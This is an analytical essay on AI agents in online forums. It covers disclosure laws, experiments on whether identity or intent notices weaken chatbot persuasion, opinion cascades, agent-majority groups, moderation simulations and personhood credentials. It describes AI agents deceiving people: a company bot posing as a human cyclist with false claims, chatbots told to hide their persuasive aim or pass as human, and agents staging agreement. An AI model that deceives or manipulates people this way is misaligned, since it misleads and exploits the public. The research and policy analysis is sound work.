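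California's law restricts anonymity less than China's measures do. It requires operators to reveal that software runs an account, without requiring anonymous human authors to reveal anything. In China, the reference number in a file could help authorities trace the file to an AI service, which may have logs of who requested it. The measures do not require authors to publish their names, but China's separate rules on registering accounts under a real identity probably matter more to someone who wants to criticise an official anonymously.

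### One comment about a battery

Suppose one of the battery company's agents writes on the cycling forum, under the name Pete, that it has ridden 3,000 kilometres on the company's battery without trouble. It does not mention that it is an AI.

If a Californian reads and answers the comment, the company has probably broken SB 1001. Software runs the account, the company gave it a human name to mislead people, the claim about riding is false, and the comment is meant to sell batteries. If a court counted each of 20 such comments as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $50,000. But the forum has no duty to investigate, and a cyclist who bought the battery could not sue under SB 1001. The attorney general would have to discover that Pete was a bot and that the company ran it.

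If the agent gave only the battery's true range and price, the case would be much weaker, because the company might not have deceived anyone about the content. The company would not be liable under SB 1001 if it clearly disclosed that Pete was a bot.

An AI-made video of Pete on a bicycle could trigger another duty. SB 1050, signed in September 2026, requires advertisements that prominently include a "synthetic performer" to disclose it. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes such a performer as an AI-made representation of a human who is not recognisable as a real person. A text comment with no such figure would not trigger this duty.

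On a Chinese forum, the company would have to declare the comment as AI-made even if every word about the battery were true. If the company didn't, the platform would find no metadata and would have to look for signs of AI in a comment only two or three sentences long. If it found any, readers would see a notice that the comment was suspected of being AI-generated, but they still wouldn't learn that a battery company had written Pete's instructions.

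## An experiment on whether disclosure weakens persuasion

The EU's duty on AI providers, California's bot law and China's labels are all based partly on the hope that people will be harder to sway if they know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU duty began to apply. They found that telling people a chatbot was an AI made almost no difference, while telling them what it was trying to do roughly halved its persuasive effect.

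### One chatbot, three notices

The experiment had 1,500 adult participants in the UK. Each rated their support for one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, then chatted with a chatbot for two to six rounds and rated the policy again. The chatbot's instructions were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Software randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the notice. The chatbot had no information about which version a person had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments.

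| Notice | People | What they saw | Average shift toward the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| Identity | 494 | The EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent | 497 | The same badge and statement, plus the position the chatbot would argue for and its actual instructions, including the one to hide its aim | 6.3 points |

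People in the last two groups had to stay on the page with the notice for at least ten seconds. Those who saw the intent notice argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative. About 15% of them explicitly disagreed in the chat, for example by writing "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They did not become significantly angrier, nor did they cut the conversation short.

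The intent notice reduced estimated persuasion on all 60 policies. This is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each policy's estimate toward the overall average. The evidence for an overall reduction is solid. Compared with the identity notice alone, the intent notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

### What the 3.7-point bound means

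Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the identity notice made no meaningful difference. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large and checks whether the data contradict this assumption. An ordinary significance test could not have shown that the notice was useless, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect.

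This takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the notice weakens persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and one to rule out that it strengthens persuasion by 3.7 points or more. Both tests succeed at the usual 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3.7 and +3.7.

After adjusting for people's starting attitudes and the policy they discussed, the difference between the identity notice and no notice was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The 90% interval runs from about −2.0 to +2.1, well inside the bound.

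The 3.7-point bound is a little generous. It equals 0.15 standard deviations in the pilot data, but it is 29% of the 12.6-point shift, so a notice that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence would have counted as having no practical effect. The interval is more informative than the bound because it makes a reduction of more than about 2 points, or 16% of the shift, unlikely.

### Nearly everyone already knew

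The identity notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. When asked afterwards who they had talked to, 98% to 99% of participants in every group said an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no notice. Nearly 30% of the people without a notice remembered seeing one.

The experiment therefore does not test a notice on an account that readers would otherwise take for a person. This case matters more for online communities, because the members who argued with the Zurich team's accounts on Reddit never said they suspected that AI had written the comments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the same caveat about AI content in social media feeds, where readers may not know who or what produced a post.

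### When readers might believe it is a person

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Of those given no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

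The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved about 1 point less than those who saw the human label, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. Older people reacted more strongly against the AI label.

The label described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than a plain "AI" badge. The messages were also impersonal and full of evidence. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more when an AI writes in a personal, human-sounding style. A cyclist's story about 3,000 kilometres on a battery depends on the writer having ridden them, whereas an argument about drug imports can be judged without knowing who wrote it.

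Two experiments compared live conversations with an AI that people believed was human to conversations with one they knew was an AI, and their results differ. In the first, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that the participant held. The researchers told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Both groups changed their minds by similar amounts. But only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

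Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) tried harder to pass their chatbot off as a person in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. The chatbot made occasional spelling mistakes, replied after a delay and had a backstory, for instance as a journalist, and the study ran only during office hours. The participants had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 when they believed they were talking to a person.

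This is the best evidence that an identity notice can weaken persuasion, but it has a serious flaw. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 182 in that group. The people who saw through the deception may have been harder to persuade. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average drop for the full group would have been 8.8 points instead of 13, and most of the gap between the two groups would have disappeared. If they had moved by 7 points, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the average would have been 11.

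The two experiments also differ in subject and date. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is involved, and that they have become more wary of chatbots. Either could be true. An identity notice may well reduce persuasion when it corrects a mistake about who is speaking, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

### An AI in a group discussion

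In a forum, several people talk to each other, and none of these experiments reproduced that. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, put four or five people in a chatroom for ten minutes to discuss whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot called Alex raised an argument nobody had mentioned yet.

Their second experiment, with 2,611 people, varied how the bot appeared:

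| Bot's role | Distinct arguments per group, no AI label | With an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary participant | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| No bot | 15.4 | – |

The label made no significant difference in either role, but the experiment did not test for equivalence, so a modest effect remains possible. As an ordinary participant, the bot did not significantly increase the number of arguments each person made, with or without the label, so the label had little effect to reduce. The experiment also measured the range of arguments people used, not whether they changed their opinions. The result is encouraging for an honest operator who wants to run a labelled discussion bot, but it provides little evidence about whether a label protects people from a manipulative bot.

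### Labels on individual posts

Labels seem to weaken persuasion more for images than for written arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labelling a post with an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.25 would move a typical reader from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. Willingness to share the post fell less, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. The difference from text makes sense because a realistic picture serves as evidence that something happened, and the label undercuts that evidence.

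In this research, disclosure often affects behaviour less than opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which disclosure changed how people rated AI content more readily than what they chose to read or share.

Labels can also affect the posts that don't have them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the remaining items more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI labels made nearby unlabelled posts seem more authentic. If only honest operators label their agents, the battery company's 30 undeclared customers could therefore look more human than they would on a forum with no labels.

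### Which part of the intent notice worked?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent notice disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The instruction to hide the goal could have accounted for much of the notice's effect, since learning that a chatbot was told to conceal something is a good reason to distrust it. An agent that openly campaigns for a cycle lane would have no such instruction to disclose, so its notice might have a weaker effect.

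Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, suggest that the details of a warning may not matter much. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they warned some people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, they also tested a more specific warning, which added the position the model would argue for. Taken together, the two warnings cut the change in people's political views by 48%. The specific warning reduced the change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that was not significant.

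If that result holds up, a forum could get much of the benefit by showing a general warning beside every declared agent, without relying on operators to describe their aims honestly. But a weather bot would then carry the same warning as a political campaign's bot.

Explicit warnings don't always work, though. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A basic AI notice had no detectable effect. When warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, people trusted it less, but they remained about as convinced that they were in the right and were no more willing to make up with the other person. People may find it easier to discount an argument about housing policy than praise for their own behaviour. An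 intent notice might therefore do little against an agent that wins members over by befriending and flattering them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list further limits. They used one model with one style of persuasion, and they chose policies on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. Their participants also had to chat for at least two rounds, whereas people on a forum could read the notice and ignore the agent. That would make the notice more effective than the experiment suggests.

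Repeated exposure would probably make the notice less effective. Someone who sees the same notice 50 times a day is likely to stop reading it, and few forums would make members wait ten seconds before each comment. Even with that delay, only 79% of participants correctly recalled the intent notice at the end of the survey.

### What disclosure can cost

An older experiment found that disclosure can have a downside even when the AI behaves well. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by betraying the other, but two players who cooperate earn more than two who betray each other. Some people played with a person and others with a bot, and the researchers misled roughly half of them about which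 it was.

Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than actual humans did. Telling people they were dealing with a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. Adding that people do better if they treat the bot like a human did not help.

Researchers have since found this "machine penalty" in many settings, but it can change. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that rewards and punishments can reduce it. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found that people can learn to favour reliable bots when they repeatedly choose their partners. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when players see only the group's combined results, the group's behaviour predicts cooperation but the partners' labels do not.

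The penalty persisted as of November 2026. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Every player was human, but the screen presented some to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less. The gap was nearly twice as large when most of the group appeared to be human as when most appeared to be AI, so labelled agents may face a smaller penalty in communities where most members are agents. Describing the AI as acting for a human made no clear difference, which suggests that naming an agent's operator won't necessarily get the agent better treatment.

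Intent notices also have drawbacks. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the notice made people view the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. It also weakened the chatbot's persuasion even though an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of its 12,681 factual claims as accurate. A health agency whose agent gave correct advice about vaccines might lose much of its influence too.

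That is a real objection to intent notices, but I don't think it is decisive. Readers who know that an agent has a goal can still check its facts, and they have more reason to do so than readers who don't know. But a voluntary rule would put honest operators at a disadvantage. If two campaigns ran the same chatbot and only one disclosed its intent, the other would shift opinion about twice as far per conversation.

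### Why identity notices are still worth having

Even if an identity notice left persuasion unchanged, people could reasonably want to know whether they are talking to a machine. Someone who gladly spends an hour consoling a grieving stranger may feel cheated on learning that the stranger was software. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that autonomy and dignity require the people affected to decide whether bots may pass as human. A bot can't ask each person for permission without revealing itself, so the decision has to be a general policy. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), favoured a "right to know" in most situations.

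The identity notice also helps moderators decide how to respond to bad posts. If a person posts 40 wrong answers about pruning roses, a moderator can talk to that person. If an agent posts them, the useful step is to find its operator, who can change its instructions. The notice does not name the operator, but a moderator who sees it knows to look for one.

Finally, software can count and filter accounts that carry a machine-readable notice. Suppose 200 comments oppose a new cycle lane, and 170 of them come from declared agents. A forum could show the agents' comments as a separate total, and members could hide them to see only their neighbours' views. The notice would then be useful even to members who never read it. None of the persuasion experiments measured this benefit.

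### What an intent notice on a forum account could say

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want intent notices to be binding and open to audit, because operators can misstate their purpose. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model, which require advertisements to identify themselves as political and name their sponsor. For one of the battery company's agents, a notice might read:

> Example Batteries runs this AI agent. Its instructions are to recommend the company's batteries to cyclists. The company runs 30 accounts on this forum. The agent's instructions last changed on 3 November.

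The full text could go on the profile, with a short version, such as "AI agent promoting Example Batteries", beside every comment. The number of accounts matters because someone who reads labelled comments from 30 accounts days apart could still take them for 30 independent recommendations.

A dishonest operator would probably prefer a technically true statement, such as "helps cyclists choose equipment". An auditor would need the agent's actual instructions to catch this. The operator could file a copy with the forum whenever the instructions change, but could also file one text and run another. If the agent uses a model hosted by an AI company, that company receives the real instructions and could confirm whether they match the filed copy. This check would not work for an open model on the operator's own computer.

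The auditor should therefore check the agent's posts as well. If a mostly helpful agent recommends the battery in one of every 50 comments, a random sample of 100 comments would have a 13% chance of containing no recommendations, and a sample of 300 would have a 0.2% chance. Checking posts would also help with agents whose instructions are as loose as TomWikiAssist's. The notice for such an agent could state that its operator has set no position, and the operator would have to update the notice if a clear pattern emerged in the posts.

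A large platform could do routine checks itself. But it benefits from busy accounts, so a regulator or an outside auditor with a legal right to see the instructions would be better placed to handle disputes. Volunteer-run servers would need a shared service, since few could read 300 comments for each agent. Operators may have legitimate reasons to keep their full instructions private, so the public could see only the summary while the auditor sees everything.

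A binding notice would make some cases easier to prove than they are under California's SB 1001. An authority would have to show only that the notice did not match the instructions or the agent's behaviour, not that the operator meant to deceive anyone.

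## Group experiments: how agents shift opinion and start cascades

Most of the persuasion experiments paired one person with one AI. In a community, people also see how many others seem to agree, and they often treat that as evidence. Agents can therefore shift opinion by agreeing with one another, even if none of them argues well.

### How sensible people start a cascade

In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how people who reason well can all copy the same mistake. Suppose members of the gardening forum post one after another on whether a new fertiliser works. At the start, both answers are equally likely. Each member has run a small trial at home, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. Members can see earlier verdicts but not the trial results.

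The first two members' trials go well, so both post that the fertiliser works. The third member's trial goes badly, but this member can work out that the first two went well. The bad trial cancels out one of the good ones, which leaves a 70% chance that the fertiliser works. The third member therefore ignores their own trial and posts that the fertiliser works. They would have posted the same thing whatever their trial showed, so their post gives the fourth member no new evidence. The fourth member and everyone after them face the same choice as the third.

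The first two trials will both be wrong 9% of the time. Including cascades that start later because the early verdicts disagree, about 16% of such forums would settle on the wrong answer, however many members they had, assuming members trust their own trial when the evidence is balanced. If 101 members posted their verdicts without seeing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong. A forum could get part of this benefit by hiding vote totals from each member until they have voted.

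The theory also explains why the first posts are so valuable to an operator. Two agents posing as gardeners could start the cascade by posting first, without any trial. But because a cascade rests on so little evidence, one convincing public trial could reverse it.

### Why 1,000 agents can count as two

A crowd's average judgment is reliable when its members make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. If *n* opinions are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have a correlation of *r*, the crowd is worth this many independent opinions:

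effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from comparing averages. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*. If the errors have a correlation of *r* with each other, the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of its original size. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally reliable.

| Agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
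|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 agents to 1,000 adds only about a fifth of one independent opinion. The 40 agents on the gardening forum would then be worth about two independent opinions. The 60 people would be worth about 15 if their errors had a correlation of 0.05, so a front page that counts every vote equally would give the agents far too much weight.

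These correlations are only illustrative. It is also hard to estimate *r* from how often agents agree, because agents also agree when they are all correct.

An experiment with AI advisers fits the idea that extra opinions soon stop helping. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People did better with three advisers than with one, but adding two more didn't help further. If the advisers had made independent mistakes, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the AIs were all trained on the same 500 cases, so their mistakes probably overlapped. People relied too heavily on the advice when the AIs strongly agreed, but a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

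### One warning, 50 identical reactions

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) show that similar agents can all react the same way without copying one another. In each round, 50 agents running on the same GPT model chose between two identical roads. A trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and close to 100 if nearly all took the same road.

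When a daily tip told the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but the crowding persisted after 100 rounds.

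People who got the same tip and warning in groups of 20 split almost evenly, because some habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes.

The researchers also ran 24 mixed groups, including eight in which agents were the majority:

| Agents among 20 players | Average trip for people | For agents | For everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 | 61.3 |
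| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

People learned to take the road that the agents avoided, even though they didn't have a good idea of how many agents there were. On average they guessed that 63% of the players were AIs when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

The effect depends on the model. Agents from two other companies also shifted toward the crowded road but did not get stuck there. Letting the first model reason before it chose prevented the worst outcome, but at its default reasoning setting, a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck even without the warning. All the agents were instructed to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

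The game rewards players for doing what others don't, so it provides little evidence about whether agents copy opinions. It is more relevant to sites that send all their agents the same instructions, as Moltbook does with its checklist. A notice that a thread needs more replies could bring every agent to it at once, so sending it to only some agents might work better. In a version of the game with 20 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes when all of them got plain travel times, 65 when five got the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 got the warning.

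### A toy model of reply chains

A simple calculation shows how a rate limit could shrink a cascade. Suppose each post triggers *R* further posts on average. The first post leads to *R* replies, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

That gives 10 posts in all when *R* is 0.9 and 2 when it is 0.5. If *R* is 1.2, the thread has about 32 posts after ten rounds of replies and is still growing.

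Suppose *R* is 0.9 on the gardening forum, with people contributing 0.3 and agents 0.6. A limit that blocks two-thirds of the agents' replies cuts their contribution to 0.2 and brings *R* down to 0.5. The average chain shrinks from 10 posts to 2, even though the limit doesn't block any replies from people. Small changes matter most when *R* is close to 1. Cutting *R* from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the average chain from 20 posts to 10.

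To lower *R*, the limit has to block replies that agents would otherwise have made. A cap of 100 posts a day doesn't change *R* if each agent writes 12 a week. An operator could get around a tighter cap by spreading the replies over more accounts. If the limit only delays replies, the chain may still reach its full length, but moderators get more time to step in. Ten rounds of replies take 10 minutes if they are a minute apart, and more than three hours if they are 20 minutes apart.

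In this toy model, every post has the same *R* and readers never lose interest. The model also leaves out the ranking that determines what they see.

Some real cascades consist of short chains of shares. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, traced three hateful posts on Bluesky that spread through coded language. Between 84% and 93% of the shares seemed to come directly from the original post, and no chain was longer than six steps. A harmless entertainment post had a chain of 40. Demoting the original post would be more useful against cascades like the three hateful ones than limiting replies to replies, which would do little.

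Some of that difference may come from the method. Huang assumed that people had shared a post directly from its author unless they followed somebody who had shared it earlier, so shares by people who found the post through someone they didn't follow were counted as direct. Three other hateful posts had chains of 24 to 38 steps, so hateful content doesn't always spread the same way.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

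In a community of only AI agents, a small group can sometimes change what all the others do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

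With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds per agent. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. Nobody coordinated this; each agent was only trying to match its current partner.

The groups also developed preferences that the individual agents lacked. When the only choices were Q and M, a new agent was about equally likely to pick either, but the groups settled on one letter more often than the other. A moderator who tested only a single agent would miss this bias.

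The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. In one case, agents abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure. In earlier experiments with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite, the tipping point was about 25%.

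The comparison between models is not quite fair. The model with the 2% result played in a population of 48, where 2% is a single agent, and remembered three rounds instead of five. All four models are also old. The choice of letter is arbitrary, so an agent has no reason to resist a change, but it might be less willing to give up a well-supported claim about tap water. The result is still a reason not to assume that a small minority of planted agents is harmless, particularly if their operator already knows which way the other agents lean.

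### What happens as the agents' share grows

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24 from none to three-quarters. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired players described the same abstract figure, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the sentences were. Players knew that some partners might be AIs but not which ones.

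| Agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

Three agents seemed to help the group agree. They mostly adopted the people's way of describing the figure, and the group agreed more closely than people did alone. With 8 or 12 agents, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement fell. With 18, agreement recovered, but the group described the figure the agents' way. The people-led group used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the agent-led group listed triangles and squares.

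The people in the agent-majority group also said they agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three agents. Anyone looking only at how similar the sentences were would have missed this. Similarly, a forum thread in which everyone repeats the same view may not reflect what the people in it think.

The study tested only one group for each share of agents, so different players might have produced a different pattern. The group with the highest share had 18 agents and only six people. Players also earned more money when their sentences matched. In that group, a person's partner was an agent 78% of the time, so copying the agents' style was the best way to earn money. Upvotes could similarly reward people for copying agents in a community where agents do most of the voting.

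In the groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. Chen and colleagues argue that hiding which members are AIs removes a useful defence against their influence. That is plausible, but they did not vary labels, and people may have guessed "AI" because they already disliked the sentence.

### A calmer network, on one run

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from a mixed group. They filled a five-by-five grid with short statements for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely accept and rewrote it.

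The researchers measured polarisation on a scale from 0, where every statement takes the same side, to 1, where the statements split evenly between the two sides. The mixed network ended at 0.20, the all-human network at 0.45, and networks containing only the AI model Grok at 0.36 on average.

The mixed and all-human networks each ran only once, on one question, so their results don't establish that agents calm people down. The Grok networks ran 21 times, and the spread of their results implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If the other networks vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be chance.

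Polarisation also fell partly because statements rejecting the claim disappeared from the mixed network. This counts as success on the polarisation measure even if the lost statements were good. The instructions given to the model also affected polarisation. When the researchers told Grok to give its own opinion instead of the group's likely view, polarisation in its networks ended at 0.57. An operator can therefore make the same model more or less conciliatory by changing a sentence in its instructions.

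### Watching another agent give in

An operator might also have one agent argue while another pretends to be persuaded. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people in Japan. An AI encouraged each of them to eat better. In three of the four versions, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow listener who was sceptical at first. In two of those versions Yuu was persuaded in the third of five turns, and in the other it stayed sceptical throughout.

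People's own acceptance rose sharply at the moment Yuu gave in. Among people who had first had a friendly chat with Yuu, those who saw it give in moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale than those who saw it hold out.

But a Yuu that gave in did not produce significantly more change than having no second agent. The clearer finding is that a sceptical Yuu made the argument 0.36 points less effective than it was with no Yuu. The title therefore overstates the case for staged agreement. A forum could use the sceptic's effect to protect its members, for instance by running a labelled agent that raises objections whenever a thread becomes one-sided. The objections would have to be good ones, since the sceptic here made people less receptive to sensible advice about food.

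In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people in a group chat with three agents. On factual questions, people changed their minds fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. They changed their minds least when one agent opposed them and two took their side. In a third version, the two supporters switched sides one after the other, and people's confidence rose late in the chat, as if evidence had been building up.

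When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often inferred that the agents were coordinating and held their original view more firmly. An operator with 30 agents might therefore persuade more people by letting the agents disagree at first and gradually come to agree. On questions of value, such as which policy to prefer, opinion shifts were smaller and less consistent.

### Testing moderation on simulated users

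Researchers use simulations because it would be unethical to start a hateful cascade on a real site to see which rule stops it. Huang built a simulation for the three coded Bluesky posts and the harmless one. A language model read the post, each user's profile and some information about the user's neighbours in the network, then estimated how likely that user was to share the post.

| Measure | Hateful cascades | Harmless cascade |
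|---|---|---|
| Hold the post for six hours | 42% smaller on average | 13% smaller |
| Remove the 10% of users who engage most with toxic posts | 7.5–12.9% smaller in the two dense networks, larger in the sparse one | 5.7% smaller |
| Add a content warning | One grew by 29–48%; the others changed little | Often slightly smaller |
| Stop all sharing after the first step | 11.7% smaller | 74% smaller |

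Holds of 5 to 30 minutes prevented less than 1.5% of the spread. A short pause between posts might therefore do little against cascades like these unless moderators used the time to act. The simulation did not test limits on how much an account may post, and the warnings described the content without mentioning AI.

Huang links the post's wider spread under a warning to the implied truth effect, but that effect benefits posts without a warning. The model may have treated the warning as a sign that hostile users would like the post.

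A more basic problem is that the simulated network contained only users who had shared the post and the links between them. Even if everyone passed a hateful post on to all their followers, it could reach only 8% to 24% of the people who had really shared it. Most of the real spread probably came through Bluesky's feeds. The percentages in the table therefore describe a small part of each hateful cascade.

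### Are simulated users a good guide?

Critics of these simulations argue that language models are poor substitutes for people, partly because their answers vary less than people's. The road experiment supports this criticism, since a traffic forecast based on the GPT agents would have predicted a jam where people split almost evenly.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) checked one simulated result against real behaviour. They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts and tried several ways to get them to engage with reliable news. When they added news posts, each extra percentage point of news in the feed raised news's share of engagement by 1.1 to 1.3 points. An earlier field study of people on YouTube found an increase of 1.36 points.

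The two results match closely, but one study counted likes, comments, shares and follows, while the other counted videos watched. In the simulation's most striking result, moving two news posts to the top of the feed raised engagement more than four times as much as adding four posts at random. There was no human study to compare this with. Li and colleagues warn that it may reflect how a language model processes a long text, since a model takes in the whole feed at once while a person scrolls through it.

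Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *IntervenSim*, added official responses, such as refutations, to a simulation and cut its percentage error by 41.6% compared with earlier systems. This helps to reproduce past events, but a better fit can't confirm what would have happened if officials had kept quiet.

A sensible approach is to use simulations to choose which rules to test on people. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes a design of this kind. It first adds agents to simulated versions of real Reddit discussions, then compares discussions among real participants with and without agents.

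The objection is weaker in a community made up mostly of agents, because most of its users are language models. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, 70% of engagement in unmodified feeds went to the first three of the 40 posts. People may not behave this way, but if agents on a real site do, moving a post down a few places could prevent most of their replies to it and votes on it. The simulated users all ran on GPT-4o-mini and had instructions to act like people on Twitter, so a site would need to test this on its own agents first.

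## Proof of personhood: limits per person instead of per account

If a site limits each account to one post every 30 minutes, an account can make 48 posts a day. An operator with 500 accounts can make 24,000 without breaking the limit. If the site applied the limit to each owner instead, the operator could make only 48.

Using 500 accounts in this way is a Sybil attack. It works wherever a site treats each account as a separate person, so it distorts votes as well as the volume of posts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2017 US government consultation on internet regulation, which received nearly 18 million comments from bots.

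To set limits per owner, a site has to know which accounts belong to the same owner. Email addresses and phone numbers don't reveal this, because one owner can get many of both. Moltbook's registration through X accounts has the same weakness. Sellers were charging 9 cents for a new Reddit account in November, so 500 accounts would cost $45 at that price.

Moderators can also look for accounts that act together, but may find them too late. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 98% of the coordinated bursts they detected on Moltbook lasted less than a day.

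### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Each issuer gives a person at most one. It would work roughly like this:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government or a non-profit. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already had a credential from it.
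2. The person's phone creates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. The private key stays secret, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. The forum doesn't learn which one.
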